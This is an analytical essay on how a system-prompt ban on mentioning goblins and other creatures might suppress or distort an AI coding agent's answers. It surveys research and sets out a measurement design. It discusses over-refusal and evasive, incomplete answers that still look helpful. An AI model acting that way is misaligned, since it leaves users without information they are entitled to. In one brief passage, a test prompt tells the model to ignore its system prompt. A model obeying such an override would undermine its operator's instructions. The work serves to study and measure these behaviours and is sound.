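Recent models are good at avoiding a single word. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on combinations of up to 12 constraints. When a forbidden word was the only constraint, the models avoided it 98% of the time. With eight or more constraints, they still avoided it 87% of the time, while many of the other constraints failed in most answers. These averages include models much weaker than GPT-5.5, but most of the bans were probably easy to follow, since a short essay can usually do without any particular word.

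Reasoning before answering also seems to help. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on a version of the party game Taboo. The model complied with the ban in 97.4% of its descriptions with reasoning and 72.2% without it.

A model can avoid a word and still reveal the idea. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven large models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story. But when the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens.

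The researchers measured such hints by having a model read two stories and pick the one written with a particular secret word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model picked correctly 78% of the time for stories by Opus 4.6, 79% for Llama 4 Maverick and 42% for GPT-5.4. When the prompt gave the word without any instruction to hide it, the figure was between 97% and 100% for four of the five models tested this way, so the instruction reduced the hints considerably in those four. It made no difference for Opus 4.6, which stayed at 78%.

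These results suggest that better models may not have outgrown the problem. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters left no detectable hints, while one with 70 billion left hints that readers identified 84% of the time. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models pay closer attention to a system prompt and write more varied text, so a word in the prompt has more chances to affect which of two equally good ideas they choose. A stronger instruction to avoid every associated theme made most models steer conspicuously away from the word. Told to hide "patience", Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds off in his car.

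If the goblin rule leaked in this way, the model might mention an imp in the error log or a haunted configuration file. But the experiment made leaks likely, because the prompt contained little besides the secret word and a story leaves the setting and plot open. The short jokes showed no leaks, and of the five models that wrote essays, only Llama 4 Maverick clearly leaked. The Codex rule, by contrast, is a small part of a long prompt, and an answer about a database offers few places for imagery other than metaphors.

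*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small test of the goblin rule in which five OpenAI models, given the full Codex prompt, answered several questions ten times each. When asked for a creature beginning with "g", GPT-5.4 answered "goblin" three times and GPT-5.2 once, while GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. No model said "goblin" when asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". A question about fantasy and adventure also produced no goblins, compared with two in 50 answers without the prompt.

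This is mildly reassuring about GPT-5.5, because strong priming should have produced at least a few goblins in 30 answers that invited them. But with only ten runs per question, a word that appears in one answer out of ten will be absent from all ten about 35% of the time. The questions also weren't about coding, where employees had noticed the habit. And GPT-5.4's three goblins may not have been violations, since a user who asks for a creature has made creatures relevant.

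### From "Paris" to goblins

The same issue makes it hard to apply Rana's results to a rule with an "unless relevant" clause. One prompt asks for the capital of France and forbids "Paris". A rule with that clause would allow "Paris", because the question calls for it. Many of the highest violation rates therefore come from prompts where such a rule would have allowed the word.

Semantic pressure can be high because the user needs the word, as when a question calls for "Paris", or because the model learned a habit of using it in training, as with a goblin in an error report. Under a gated rule, the model should use the word in the first case and avoid it in the second. An experiment with an ungated ban can show that an instruction not to use a word has limited force, and that the force needed depends on how inclined the model was to use the word, but it can't show whether a model treats the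 two cases differently.

The goblin rule also covers a subject, and its catch-all, "other animals or creatures", extends to creatures it doesn't name. Leaving out a name may not prevent priming. Ramnauth and Scassellati also tested bans that only described the concept, such as one on large white mammals in arctic regions, and could still detect the concept inside the model. The catch-all is much vaguer than that description, so any priming of a particular animal, such as a frog, should be weaker than that of "goblin".

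Finally, a model that counts an apt metaphor as relevant will interpret the instruction as allowing a goblin, so a goblin in an answer doesn't necessarily mean that the habit overcame the instruction. The user sees the same result in both cases. More emphasis on "never" might help against the habit but would do little if the model is misreading the "unless it is relevant" exception.

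## What else the rule suppresses or changes

Even when a model correctly decides that a pigeon is relevant, the rule could still affect what it writes about the pigeon. The argument that such rules are harmless depends on the model answering a relevant question as it would have without the rule. It also depends on the ban not affecting anything it wasn't meant to affect, which an experiment can test more directly than a close reading of the wording can.

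Suppose a wildlife rescue centre asks Codex to build its website, including a short welcome text. The rule could change the text in three ways.

- Collateral suppression: the text invites visitors to meet "our patients" and never mentions hedgehogs or owls.
- Spread: the text names the animals but loses its humour, including a joke about the volunteers' tea.
- Changed treatment: the hedgehogs appear, but in one stiff sentence that explains why the page mentions them.

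A search for animal names would detect only a drop in mentions of animals such as hedgehogs and owls. Effects beyond the words a rule names aren't always bad. OpenAI would presumably be pleased if the goblin rule also led GPT-5.5 to stop calling functions "cursed toasters", but if it led the model to stop joking altogether, the rule would conflict with the personality text in the same prompt.

### Five models with and without the Codex prompt

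The only direct evidence on these effects seems to be the small LessWrong test from April 2026, which ran five OpenAI models at high reasoning effort with and without the Codex prompt. The table gives the number of answers out of ten, first without the prompt and then with it.

| Model | "Goblin" as favourite word that fits g…n | "Goblin" as a creature that starts with G | Goblins called "good", not "bad" |
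|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 10 → 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 → 0 | 5 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 2 → 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 10 |

Across the five models, "goblin" fell from 11 of 50 answers to none when the user asked for a favourite word, but only from five to four when the user asked for a creature. Models that avoided the word only when it was irrelevant would produce roughly this pattern. But both totals depend on just two models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and on the creature question one of them used the word more often and the other less.

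GPT-5.2's drop from five to one is the test's best candidate for collateral suppression, because a goblin is a correct answer to a request for a creature starting with G. With the prompt, the model mostly said "giraffe" and twice said "griffin". The catch-all covers griffins as much as the list covers goblins, so if the rule caused the change, the six listed names affected GPT-5.2 more than the catch-all did. The user lost nothing, since any such creature would do.

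GPT-5.5, the model for which OpenAI wrote the rule, said "giraffe" all ten times in both conditions. A giraffe is one of the "other animals", so the rule doesn't act as a blanket ban on animals when the user asks for one. But a one-word answer can't show whether GPT-5.5 would write about giraffes as freely as it did without the rule. The question also told the model to ignore its system prompt, and if GPT-5.5 had done so, its answers wouldn't show how it applies the rule. It probably didn't, because when the author asked GPT-5.5 the same question in the ChatGPT app, one of the five replies objected to the attempt to override its instructions.

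On the favourite-word question, GPT-5.5 answered "garden" nine times and "green" once without the Codex prompt. With the prompt, it answered "gumption" seven times and "garden" three times. The rule concerns none of these words, so the prompt can change most of a model's answers even when the original answers contain no goblins. The cause of this change is unknown, but it may also explain why GPT-5.2's eight goblins disappeared.

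The largest change came when the author asked whether goblins are good or bad. With the rule in place, GPT-5.5 went from ten answers of "bad" to ten of "good", and GPT-5.4 went from eight of "bad" to none. Chance is unlikely to explain such a complete reversal, even with only ten samples. The rule allows the model to mention goblins here because the question is about them, so if the goblin sentence caused the reversal, it changes answers even when the subject is relevant. The direction of the change is odd, because if forbidding a subject made the model dislike it, GPT-5.5 should have kept saying "bad".

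### One sentence in 3,500 words

The test doesn't show that the goblin rule caused any of these changes, because its author added the whole Codex prompt, not just the rule. The base instructions are more than 3,500 words long, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* (2026). The goblin sentence has 25 words and occurs twice, so it makes up less than 1.5% of the added text.

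The personality text is the most likely cause of the reversal. It describes a playful agent with a taste for wry humour, and "good" is a more playful answer to a question about goblins than the conventional "bad". "Gumption" is also a livelier word than "garden". GPT-5.5 seems to connect humour with goblins, too. One commenter on the LessWrong post had asked it for a wry sense of humour in ChatGPT, and in one conversation it brought up goblins and tiny hats every other turn. This is a single anecdote, but it is consistent with OpenAI's finding that creature words clustered in the Nerdy personality.

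The rule could still have contributed indirectly. A model that has just read two instructions never to talk about goblins, and then gets a question about goblins, might conclude that the user is joking about the rule and join in. GPT-5.2 had the same prompt and still answered "bad" nine times, so a simple explanation is unlikely to be enough.

The test also put the older models in a situation that never occurred in Codex. According to Ars Technica's report, their own prompts in the same file lack the goblin sentence. The drop in GPT-5.2's goblin mentions is therefore evidence of how a model can react to this prompt, but not of what Codex users saw.

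Running OpenAI's command for deleting the goblin lines would separate the effect of the rule from that of the personality text. If GPT-5.5 goes back to calling goblins bad, the rule is responsible, and if it still calls them good, something else in the prompt is. The test would take a few minutes, but nobody seems to have published the result.

### Reports from users

Keyword searches of the web and the news found no reports of Codex refusing or evading a user's question about an animal. Such searches could easily miss complaints in the Codex issue tracker, on Reddit or in OpenAI's own forum, so isolated cases may exist. None of the comments displayed in the Slashdot discussion describes one. Readers there mostly joked about *Fight Club* and argued about whether a coding tool needs a personality. One worried that OpenAI could use the same method to keep politicians, crime or corruption out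 of conversations.

Users easily noticed the opposite failure. The Business Insider article that Techflie reposted describes a screenshot in which GPT-5.5 recommended camera equipment for anyone who wanted "filthy neon sparkle goblin mode". Eric Provencher, who founded the coding tool Repo Prompt, posted a message in which the model wrote that it would not leave "a little perf gremlin running unattended". An OpenAI engineer apologised and said they thought the company had fixed the problem.

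The lack of complaints is fairly good evidence against blatant failures. Codex had millions of users and people were already joking about the rule, so if an agent had refused to discuss the goblins in someone's game, the user would very likely have posted about it. The lack of complaints is almost no evidence against omissions that users are unlikely to notice, such as advice on balcony nets that never mentions pigeons.

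### Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones

Collateral suppression resembles over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one. Safety researchers have studied over-refusal for years. XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, tests for it with 250 safe prompts that sound alarming and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a program. A safety-trained model might refuse to answer because of the word "kill". If a model took the goblin rule too literally, the problem word would be "python", because a python is also a snake.

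Over-refusal remains common in some types of model. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested audio-input models on requests that seem harmful but are not, and found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. These figures are weak evidence about text models, or even about how the same models would perform on other tests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of models with downloadable weights, warns that such results depend heavily on the benchmark, the judge, the mix of prompts and the setting in which people use the model.

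*AOR-Bench* also tested the models under three system prompts, and changing the prompt could noticeably change how many harmless requests the same model refused. Some models refused more under a prompt that called for scrutiny than under one that called for helpfulness. In others, the scrutiny prompt made little difference or even reduced refusals in certain categories. The wording of a system prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will refuse more or fewer harmless requests.

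Whether the goblin rule could cause the same problem depends on why over-refusal happens. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes several explanations from earlier work. One is that models focus too much on particular harmful words. The goblin rule could have a similar effect because it lists six words, and a model that reacted to the word "pigeon" itself would pay too little attention to whether the user needs to hear about pigeons. Another explanation is that the requests are ambiguous and the model lacks the context to resolve them. This fits the goblin rule even better, because the rule tells the model to leave the animal out unless it is unambiguously relevant.

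Over-refusal is largely a product of safety training. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes how training a model to block more harmful requests can also make it reject more harmless ones. OpenAI never trained GPT-5.5 to treat pigeons as dangerous, and if anything its training made the model favor them. The model is therefore unlikely to refuse outright to discuss birds. Vague or incomplete answers are more plausible, because they would comply with the rule and still appear helpful.

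Many tests of over-refusal are not designed to catch answers such as one that calls goblins "the enemy units". *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to decide whether a response is an "unwarranted denial". In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), one of the training judges checks for direct refusals, with phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that". The goblin answer would pass both checks.

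The second of these papers also has a five-point severity scale that comes closer. A score of 1 is a direct answer. A score of 2 covers hedging, limited compliance and answers that may omit key details, and most collateral suppression would fall here. A score of 5 is for a model that refuses "even safe adjacent requests", which would be like Codex refusing to discuss balcony netting because birds might come up. The scale doesn't capture answers that are complete but stiff, since it measures only how much the model withholds.

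### Damage to neighbouring concepts

In another line of research, called unlearning, researchers change a trained model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) so that it can no longer answer questions about a dangerous subject. They then want to know what else the model has forgotten.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured this as a function of distance from the target. For any concept c, they calculate the loss

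Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c),

where θ is the original model, θ′ is the altered one, and U is the share of questions about c that a model answers correctly. The ripple effect at distance x is the average of Δ over all concepts at that distance from the target. If a model scores 70% on questions about flu before it unlearns anthrax and 60% afterwards, the loss for flu is 10 points.

Rinberg and colleagues found the neighbours by extracting 584 topics from a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons and looking up the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each. A language model wrote about 353,000 questions from the articles. The researchers then compared Llama3-8B-Instruct with versions altered by eight unlearning methods. Accuracy fell most near the target. Under most methods it recovered with distance, but two methods caused steep losses at every distance. How accuracy changed with distance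 depended mainly on the method, and the researchers got nearly the same results when they tried two of the methods on other models.

They also found that the altered models did much worse on the original test questions than on questions about the most closely related topics. They think the methods partly suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concept in place. A tester who looked only at the original questions would overestimate how much the model had forgotten and miss the damage to more distant topics.

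*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) explains why unlearning one fact can also weaken related ones. Training a model to be less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" could weaken the fact itself, but it could also weaken the model's grasp of what "capital" means, or of the need for an answer after "is". The paper estimates that unlearning the fact about Paris also unlearns that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. That figure measures how similar the weight changes for the two facts would be, not how often the model would get Madrid wrong.

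This mechanism does not apply to the goblin rule, because a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The rule leaves GPT-5.5's information about pigeons intact, and a user who deletes the two lines restores whatever they suppressed. Any effect on related subjects must come from how the model interprets the instruction.

Interpretation might still produce a similar curve. Telling a model to avoid pigeons could slightly reduce its mentions of doves, reduce mentions of sparrows even less, and leave mentions of balconies unchanged. The catch-all makes this less likely because it bans doves and giraffes as much as pigeons. A model that took it literally would mention all animals less often by the same amount, and everything else as often as before. Distance in meaning may also be the wrong measure. When Rinberg and colleagues looked up neighbours of the herbicide Agent Orange, they got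 an album called *Agent Orange* and an article on blood oranges. A ban on ogres could similarly affect mentions of the OGRE graphics engine because of the shared spelling.

Neighbour damage is a more realistic worry for OpenAI's permanent fix, which was to filter examples with creature words out of the training data for later models. Unlike an instruction, training changes the model's weights. OpenAI hasn't said whether the filter kept legitimate uses of "frog" or proper answers about pigeons. A filter that only searched for words would have discarded good examples along with the tics. Leaving out examples is still much less drastic than unlearning. A model whose fine-tuning data contains no mention of pigeons can still use what it learned about them from ordinary text earlier in training, provided OpenAI didn't filter that text too.

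### Words that colour an answer

The rule could also push answers towards creatures by naming them. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, introduced the term "semantic leakage" for cases where an irrelevant word in the prompt affects what a model writes. When they told GPT-4o that a man likes yellow and asked for his job, it answered that he was a school bus driver. For a man who likes ants, the answer for his favourite food was ant-covered chocolate.

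To measure this leakage, the researchers wrote 109 prompts containing an irrelevant concept and paired each with a control prompt that lacked it. A pair scores 1 if the answer to the prompt with the concept is closer in meaning to that concept than the control answer is, 0 if the control answer is closer, and 0.5 for a tie. With no leakage, the average would be 50%. All 13 models scored well above that, and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 85%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than the versions without that training.

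Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether models leak a concept only because they are making a reasonable guess about one person. They gave the concept to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when the sentences were about the same person. The effect also extended to stereotypes. Models said a person was probably female in 34.8% of answers after reading that the person had walked past a place such as a cosmetics store, or had otherwise come across something stereotypically female, compared with 14.2% when the person was just walking down the street.

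This mechanism plausibly applies to a rule with an "unless" clause, because a word seems to influence answers just by being in the prompt, and the Codex prompt lists six creatures twice. Leakage would make answers slightly more whimsical or folkloric, which is the opposite of what OpenAI wanted. GPT-5.2's two griffins would fit, and perhaps also the three times it chose "galleon" as its favourite word, though with so few answers this could easily be chance. The effect should also be much weaker in Codex than in these experiments. Chen and colleagues kept their prompts to one or two sentences so that there was almost no other text to dilute the irrelevant word's influence. Their prompts also mentioned the concept without forbidding it.

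Holtzman and West's secret-word experiment, which did forbid models from mentioning a word, is the closest controlled evidence that a ban affects more than the word itself. In one version, a model had to tell a story written under the ban from one whose writer had no secret word. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time about its own stories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 74%, so the ban had changed the stories even though the word never appeared in them. GPT-5.4, the closest relative of GPT-5.5 in the study, was right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its stories under the ban seemed slightly less connected to the word than those written without the ban, which suggests that GPT-5.4 avoided the whole theme as well as the word.

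All five models that the researchers compared left clearer traces of the word when the instruction was in the user's message instead of the system prompt. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 78% to 94%, and Sonnet 4.6 from 71% to 87%. AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md reach the model as user messages, so users who write their own rule against goblins in those files may get more spread than OpenAI gets from the system prompt, at least in open-ended writing. For a bug fix, the difference is probably negligible.

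The same experiment shows that a ban can lead a model to keep using the same replacement. When Holtzman and West told Sonnet 4.6 to avoid every theme connected with its secret word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, for words as unrelated as "violin", "copper" and "entropy". When the secret word was "lighthouse", the story took place in a hospital waiting room and had no lighthouse. Similarly, a Codex agent might always explain inheritance with cars and lorries, because the usual dogs and cats are animals. Each explanation would be good, and only someone who compared dozens of them would notice that animals were missing.

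## How to measure compliance and collateral suppression

To isolate the effect of OpenAI's goblin sentence, a test needs user prompts that do and don't call for a creature, system prompts with and without that sentence, and enough answers to distinguish a real change from chance. The same design works for any instruction not to mention something unless it is relevant, but GPT-5.5 and the Codex prompt are a convenient example.

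### Labelling the prompts

Annotators first label each user prompt by whether a good answer needs to mention the target ("needed"), could mention it ("optional") or should leave it out ("out of place"). Among the hard cases about relevance, the birds on the balcony are probably "needed", the bedtime story "optional" and the test that fails only sometimes "out of place". Annotators should see any files that come with the prompt but none of the model's answers, because a fluent answer that doesn't mention pigeons might persuade them that the mention wasn't needed.

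They shouldn't see the rule either. Someone who has just read "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" may decide that pigeons don't belong on the balcony, and the test would count their omission as a success. Measuring compliance requires a second set of labels, from people who have read the rule and judge which mentions it permits. With both sets, the test can identify answers that obeyed the rule but left out something the user needed.

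The most useful prompts are matched sets. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used groups of four questions to test whether models know when an action is warranted. One group pairs both a humidifier and a dehumidifier with a very dry room and a dangerously wet one. All four questions require the same knowledge, and the right answer for each machine depends on the room's humidity. A set for the goblin rule could include a game project with a bug in either the `Goblin` class or the save menu, and a balcony with either a bird problem or a leak. A model that mentions goblins whenever it sees a game would fail the save-menu prompt.

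Annotators will disagree about some prompts. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving them examples of appropriate use as well as errors, and reporting both the level of agreement and the unresolved cases. Dropping every disputed prompt would make the test too easy, since those are the prompts where a strict rule is most likely to do harm. It is better to calculate the main results from the prompts most annotators agree on and report the others separately.

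Wrong labels make the model's judgement look worse than it is. Suppose a model mentions the target in 90% of the answers that need it and 10% of those where it doesn't belong. If one label in ten is wrong in each group, the measured rates would be 82% and 18%.

### Four system prompts

The model answers every user prompt under each of these system prompts:

| System prompt | Contents |
|---|---|
| Full | The Codex base instructions, unchanged |
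| Without the sentence | The same text with both copies of the goblin sentence deleted |
| Sentence alone | Only the goblin sentence |
| Substitute ban | The full text, with both copies replaced by an equally long ban on something unrelated |

The substitute instruction could forbid "violins, tubas, banjos, harps, flutes, bagpipes, or other instruments or melodies", with the same "unless" clause. A ban on furniture would be a bad control for a coding agent, because "table" can also mean a database table.

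The main comparison is between the full prompt and the same prompt without the goblin rule, which measures the rule's effect where OpenAI put it. Replacing the rule with a ban on violins helps explain that effect. If creatures also become rarer under the violin ban, part of the goblin rule's effect comes from having any strict ban in the prompt, perhaps because it makes the model more cautious in general. Any further drop under the goblin rule comes from naming creatures.

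Running the model with only this sentence as the system prompt shows whether the rule's effect depends on the rest of the prompt. A model might interpret the ban by its purpose when it appears near rules against other tics, and more literally when it appears alone. But this run also lacks the full prompt's playful personality, which may itself produce goblins, so a difference between the two could come from either change. A fifth run with no system prompt solves this problem by letting the tester compare the sentence's effect on its own with its effect inside the Codex prompt.

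The tester should mix the conditions together instead of running them one after another. Developers sometimes replace a model without changing its name, as Xiaomi did with MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 25 September 2026, according to Wu and colleagues. If that happened between two conditions, the new model's behavior would look like an effect of the rule.

Tests should also vary reasoning effort. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share of the training advice grew, but with reasoning on, they showed no detectable shift even when that share was three-quarters. Kaplan studied training, not instructions, but a side effect of the goblin rule could similarly appear only at low effort.

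### Two rates

Let W be the share of answers that mention the target when the prompt calls for it, and U the share that mention it when the prompt doesn't. The instruction's benefit is how much U falls when the instruction is added to an otherwise identical prompt, and its collateral suppression is how much W falls with the same change.

Prompts where mentioning the target is optional need a separate rate. A goblin in a bedtime story is not an error, so including such stories in U would reward a model for avoiding goblins. The main figure for U should come only from prompts where the target is out of place.

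A test has to measure both rates. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of a person who looks at 25 faces they have seen before and says they recognise every one. They may have an excellent memory, or they may say yes to any face. Similarly, a test with only questions about payroll databases and configuration errors would give a perfect score to a model that never mentions animals.

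Wu and colleagues define a slightly different measure, the share of all answers with at least one unnecessary use of an expression. Judging each answer takes more work, but this measure catches a case that W and U miss. For example, W counts an answer about balcony nets as a success when it correctly mentions pigeons but then calls the drainpipe a little goblin.

### Judgement and reticence

If W and U both fall, the rule may have made the model better at telling when the target is relevant, or only less willing to mention it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for studies of perception and memory, separates these two possibilities. It treats the model as if it formed an impression of how relevant the target is and mentioned the target whenever that impression exceeded a threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give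 the formulas, which in this notation are

d′ = z(W) − z(U)

c = −½[z(W) + z(U)].

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. The first measure, d′, is 0 if the model mentions the target equally often in both groups of prompts, and increases as the model separates the groups better. The second, c, is the model's threshold for mentioning the target. It is positive if the model leans towards leaving the target out and negative if it leans towards mentioning it.

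Stanislaw and Todorov describe a finding that changing the definition of reasonable doubt affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they distinguished guilty defendants from innocent ones. The words "absolutely and unambiguously" in the goblin rule could affect a model in the same way.

The figures in this table are invented:

| Case | W | U | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
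| With the rule: a quieter model | 0.70 | 0.02 | 2.58 | 0.76 |
| With the rule: better judgement | 0.90 | 0.02 | 3.34 | 0.39 |
| With the rule: half of all mentions lost at random | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.52 | 0.89 |

In the second row, U has fallen by 8 points and W by 20. Since d′ has hardly changed and c has risen from 0 to 0.76, the rule reduced mentions without improving the model's judgement of relevance. In the third row, the rule removed the same number of unwarranted mentions without reducing the legitimate ones. The last row shows what would happen if the model dropped every second mention regardless of relevance.

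A single accuracy score would hide these differences. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, accuracy falls from 90% to 84% between the first two rows, which looks like a decline in judgement. Dong and colleagues found a real case when testing whether models knew when to use a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, with both kinds of example weighted equally. But Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

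A rule can be worth having even if it only makes the model mention creatures less often overall. Suppose one Codex request in a hundred calls for a creature. Over 10,000 requests, the rule in the second row would prevent about 790 unwarranted mentions and lose 20 legitimate ones. OpenAI would be right to keep it unless losing a legitimate mention were about 40 times as bad as seeing an unwarranted one. This result depends heavily on how common each kind of request is, which can't be learned from a test that uses equal numbers of each.

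### Limits of d′ and c

The theory assumes that one impression of relevance determines every mention, but a verbal tic may not work that way. GPT-5.5 may call a bug a goblin out of habit, without treating goblins as relevant. A rule that weakened the habit would lower U and raise d′ without making the model any better at judging relevance, so it is safer to read d′ as a measure of how well the mentions match the need for them.

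The formulas also assume that impressions of relevance vary equally in both groups. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested how well models distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and found that the equivalent assumption failed for every model, with the ratio of the two standard deviations between 0.52 and 0.84 instead of 1. If the ratio were 0.6 in the invented example, raising the threshold until U fell to 0.02 would lower W only to about 0.79. The observed 0.70 would then mean the model's judgement had got worse.

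To find the ratio, the tester needs several pairs of rates, each measured at a different threshold. The tester could run the rule with "unless relevant", "unless clearly relevant" and the original wording, and see how W and U change together. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models recognise AI-written text, used a similar check by varying the order of the answer options and the stated share of AI texts, neither of which should affect how well a model tells the texts apart.

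Perfect scores cause another problem because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of answers with a mention and 1 to the number of prompts in each group. Stanislaw and Todorov report that its advocates apply it to all results, not just extreme ones. But after correction, a perfect result gives a d′ of about 4.0 with 20 prompts per group and 5.6 with 200, so the value depends mostly on the number of prompts. Adding harder prompts is a better remedy.

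Finally, c depends on which prompts the tester chose. The values for the four system prompts are comparable with each other because they share the same user prompts, but not with a value from a test of a different rule that used different prompts.

### Measuring spread

To see how far the rule reaches, the tester repeats the measurement for pigeons, sparrows, horses and trees. Pigeons are on the list. Only the catch-all covers sparrows and horses, and sparrows are much more like pigeons. Trees are outside the rule altogether. Each concept needs its own prompts, some that call for it and some that don't. The pattern in W would then help show how the model interprets the ban:

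| How the model applies the rule | Pigeon | Sparrow | Horse | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the listed words only | Falls | No change | No change | No change |
| Less with distance from the list | Falls most | Falls | Falls slightly | No change |
| To all animals, literally | Falls | Falls | Falls | No change |
| As a reason for general caution | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

If a model interprets the rule by its purpose, W would not fall for any of them, while U would fall for creature metaphors of all kinds. If W falls for trees, a similar fall under the substitute ban on violins would mean that strict bans make the model more reticent whatever their subject.

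### What counting words misses

A program can search the answers for names of creatures, but it needs to recognise when those names have other meanings, because coding agents often write about directory trees, Trojan horses and Python. The tester should also score final answers, progress updates and code separately, since the two copies of the goblin sentence apply only to messages to the user.

Evasive paraphrase is harder to detect. Before seeing any answers, annotators can list the facts each answer needs, such as the mesh size for pigeons. They can then sort the answers into those that name the target, those that convey the facts in other words, and those that leave the facts out. "The enemy units" usually belongs in the second category, and "netting of a suitable size" in the third. Both phrases lower W, but only omitting the facts deprives the user of information.

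To measure answer quality, raters can blindly compare two answers to the same question, one generated with the rule in the prompt and one without it. The most informative pairs are those in which both answers mention the target. If raters still prefer the answer generated without the rule, or if that answer contains much more about the target, the rule changes answers even when the model treats the target as relevant.

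Tone needs separate ratings, mainly on prompts unrelated to animals. Raters can score humour and count metaphors of every kind. Wu and colleagues warn that a list of banned words can change the surface of a text without changing the model's judgments. If the model replaces goblins with cursed toasters, U for goblins will look excellent even though the habit has survived. Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting the length of answers, because longer answers have more room for any expression. A rule that shortened answers would therefore reduce mentions of goblins even if it had no other effect.

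### Errors by model judges

Thousands of answers are too many for people to read closely, so a language model would probably do most of the scoring. Its raw counts are biased. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians have long used for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here p is the share of answers the judge flags, q₁ is the share of real cases it flags, and q₀ is the share of other answers it correctly leaves alone. Suppose a judge flags 90% of evasive answers but also 30% of ordinary ones. If it flags 30% of all answers, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0, so every flag could be a mistake.

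The tester has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from answers that people have also labelled. For this example, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled answers would narrow the uncertainty to less than ten percentage points. Their method assumes that the labellers agree or have a procedure for settling disputes, so it can't correct for a vague definition of "evasive".

Estimating the judge's errors once and applying the same correction to every condition would be risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions and found that both judges graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. When accuracy differs like this, a shared correction could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The goblin test could have the same problem, because a judge may find it harder to notice what is missing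 from the smooth, complete-looking answers that the rule encourages. It would therefore be safer to have people label a sample of answers from each system prompt.

### How many prompts

A test needs 201 relevant prompts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in W from 0.90 to 0.80, according to MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table for separate groups. It needs 64 per condition to detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.70 with the same probability.

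The goblin test can use fewer prompts because every condition uses the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages, since some questions are easier than others for any model. Suppose the rule removes the mention from 15% of prompts and adds one to 5%. The fall is still 10 points, but the standard formula for paired yes-or-no results gives a sample size of about 155 prompts. Nobody knows these percentages in advance, so 200 is a sensible minimum.

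Asking the same question many times doesn't replace asking new questions. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the usual correction, which divides the total number of answers by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. If ρ is 0.5, the 200 answers from 20 prompts with ten answers each are equivalent to about 36 independent answers.

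Repeating each prompt a few times still helps, because a model may mention pigeons in one answer and not in the next. Miller suggests averaging the scores of each prompt's answers, then calculating the error from those averages. In an illustrative case where difficulty is spread evenly across prompts, two answers per prompt reduce the variance of the result by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Paraphrases of one prompt are not independent, so Kaplan treats each question and its six paraphrases as one unit. The software library *evalci* (2026) can estimate errors by resampling whole groups like these.

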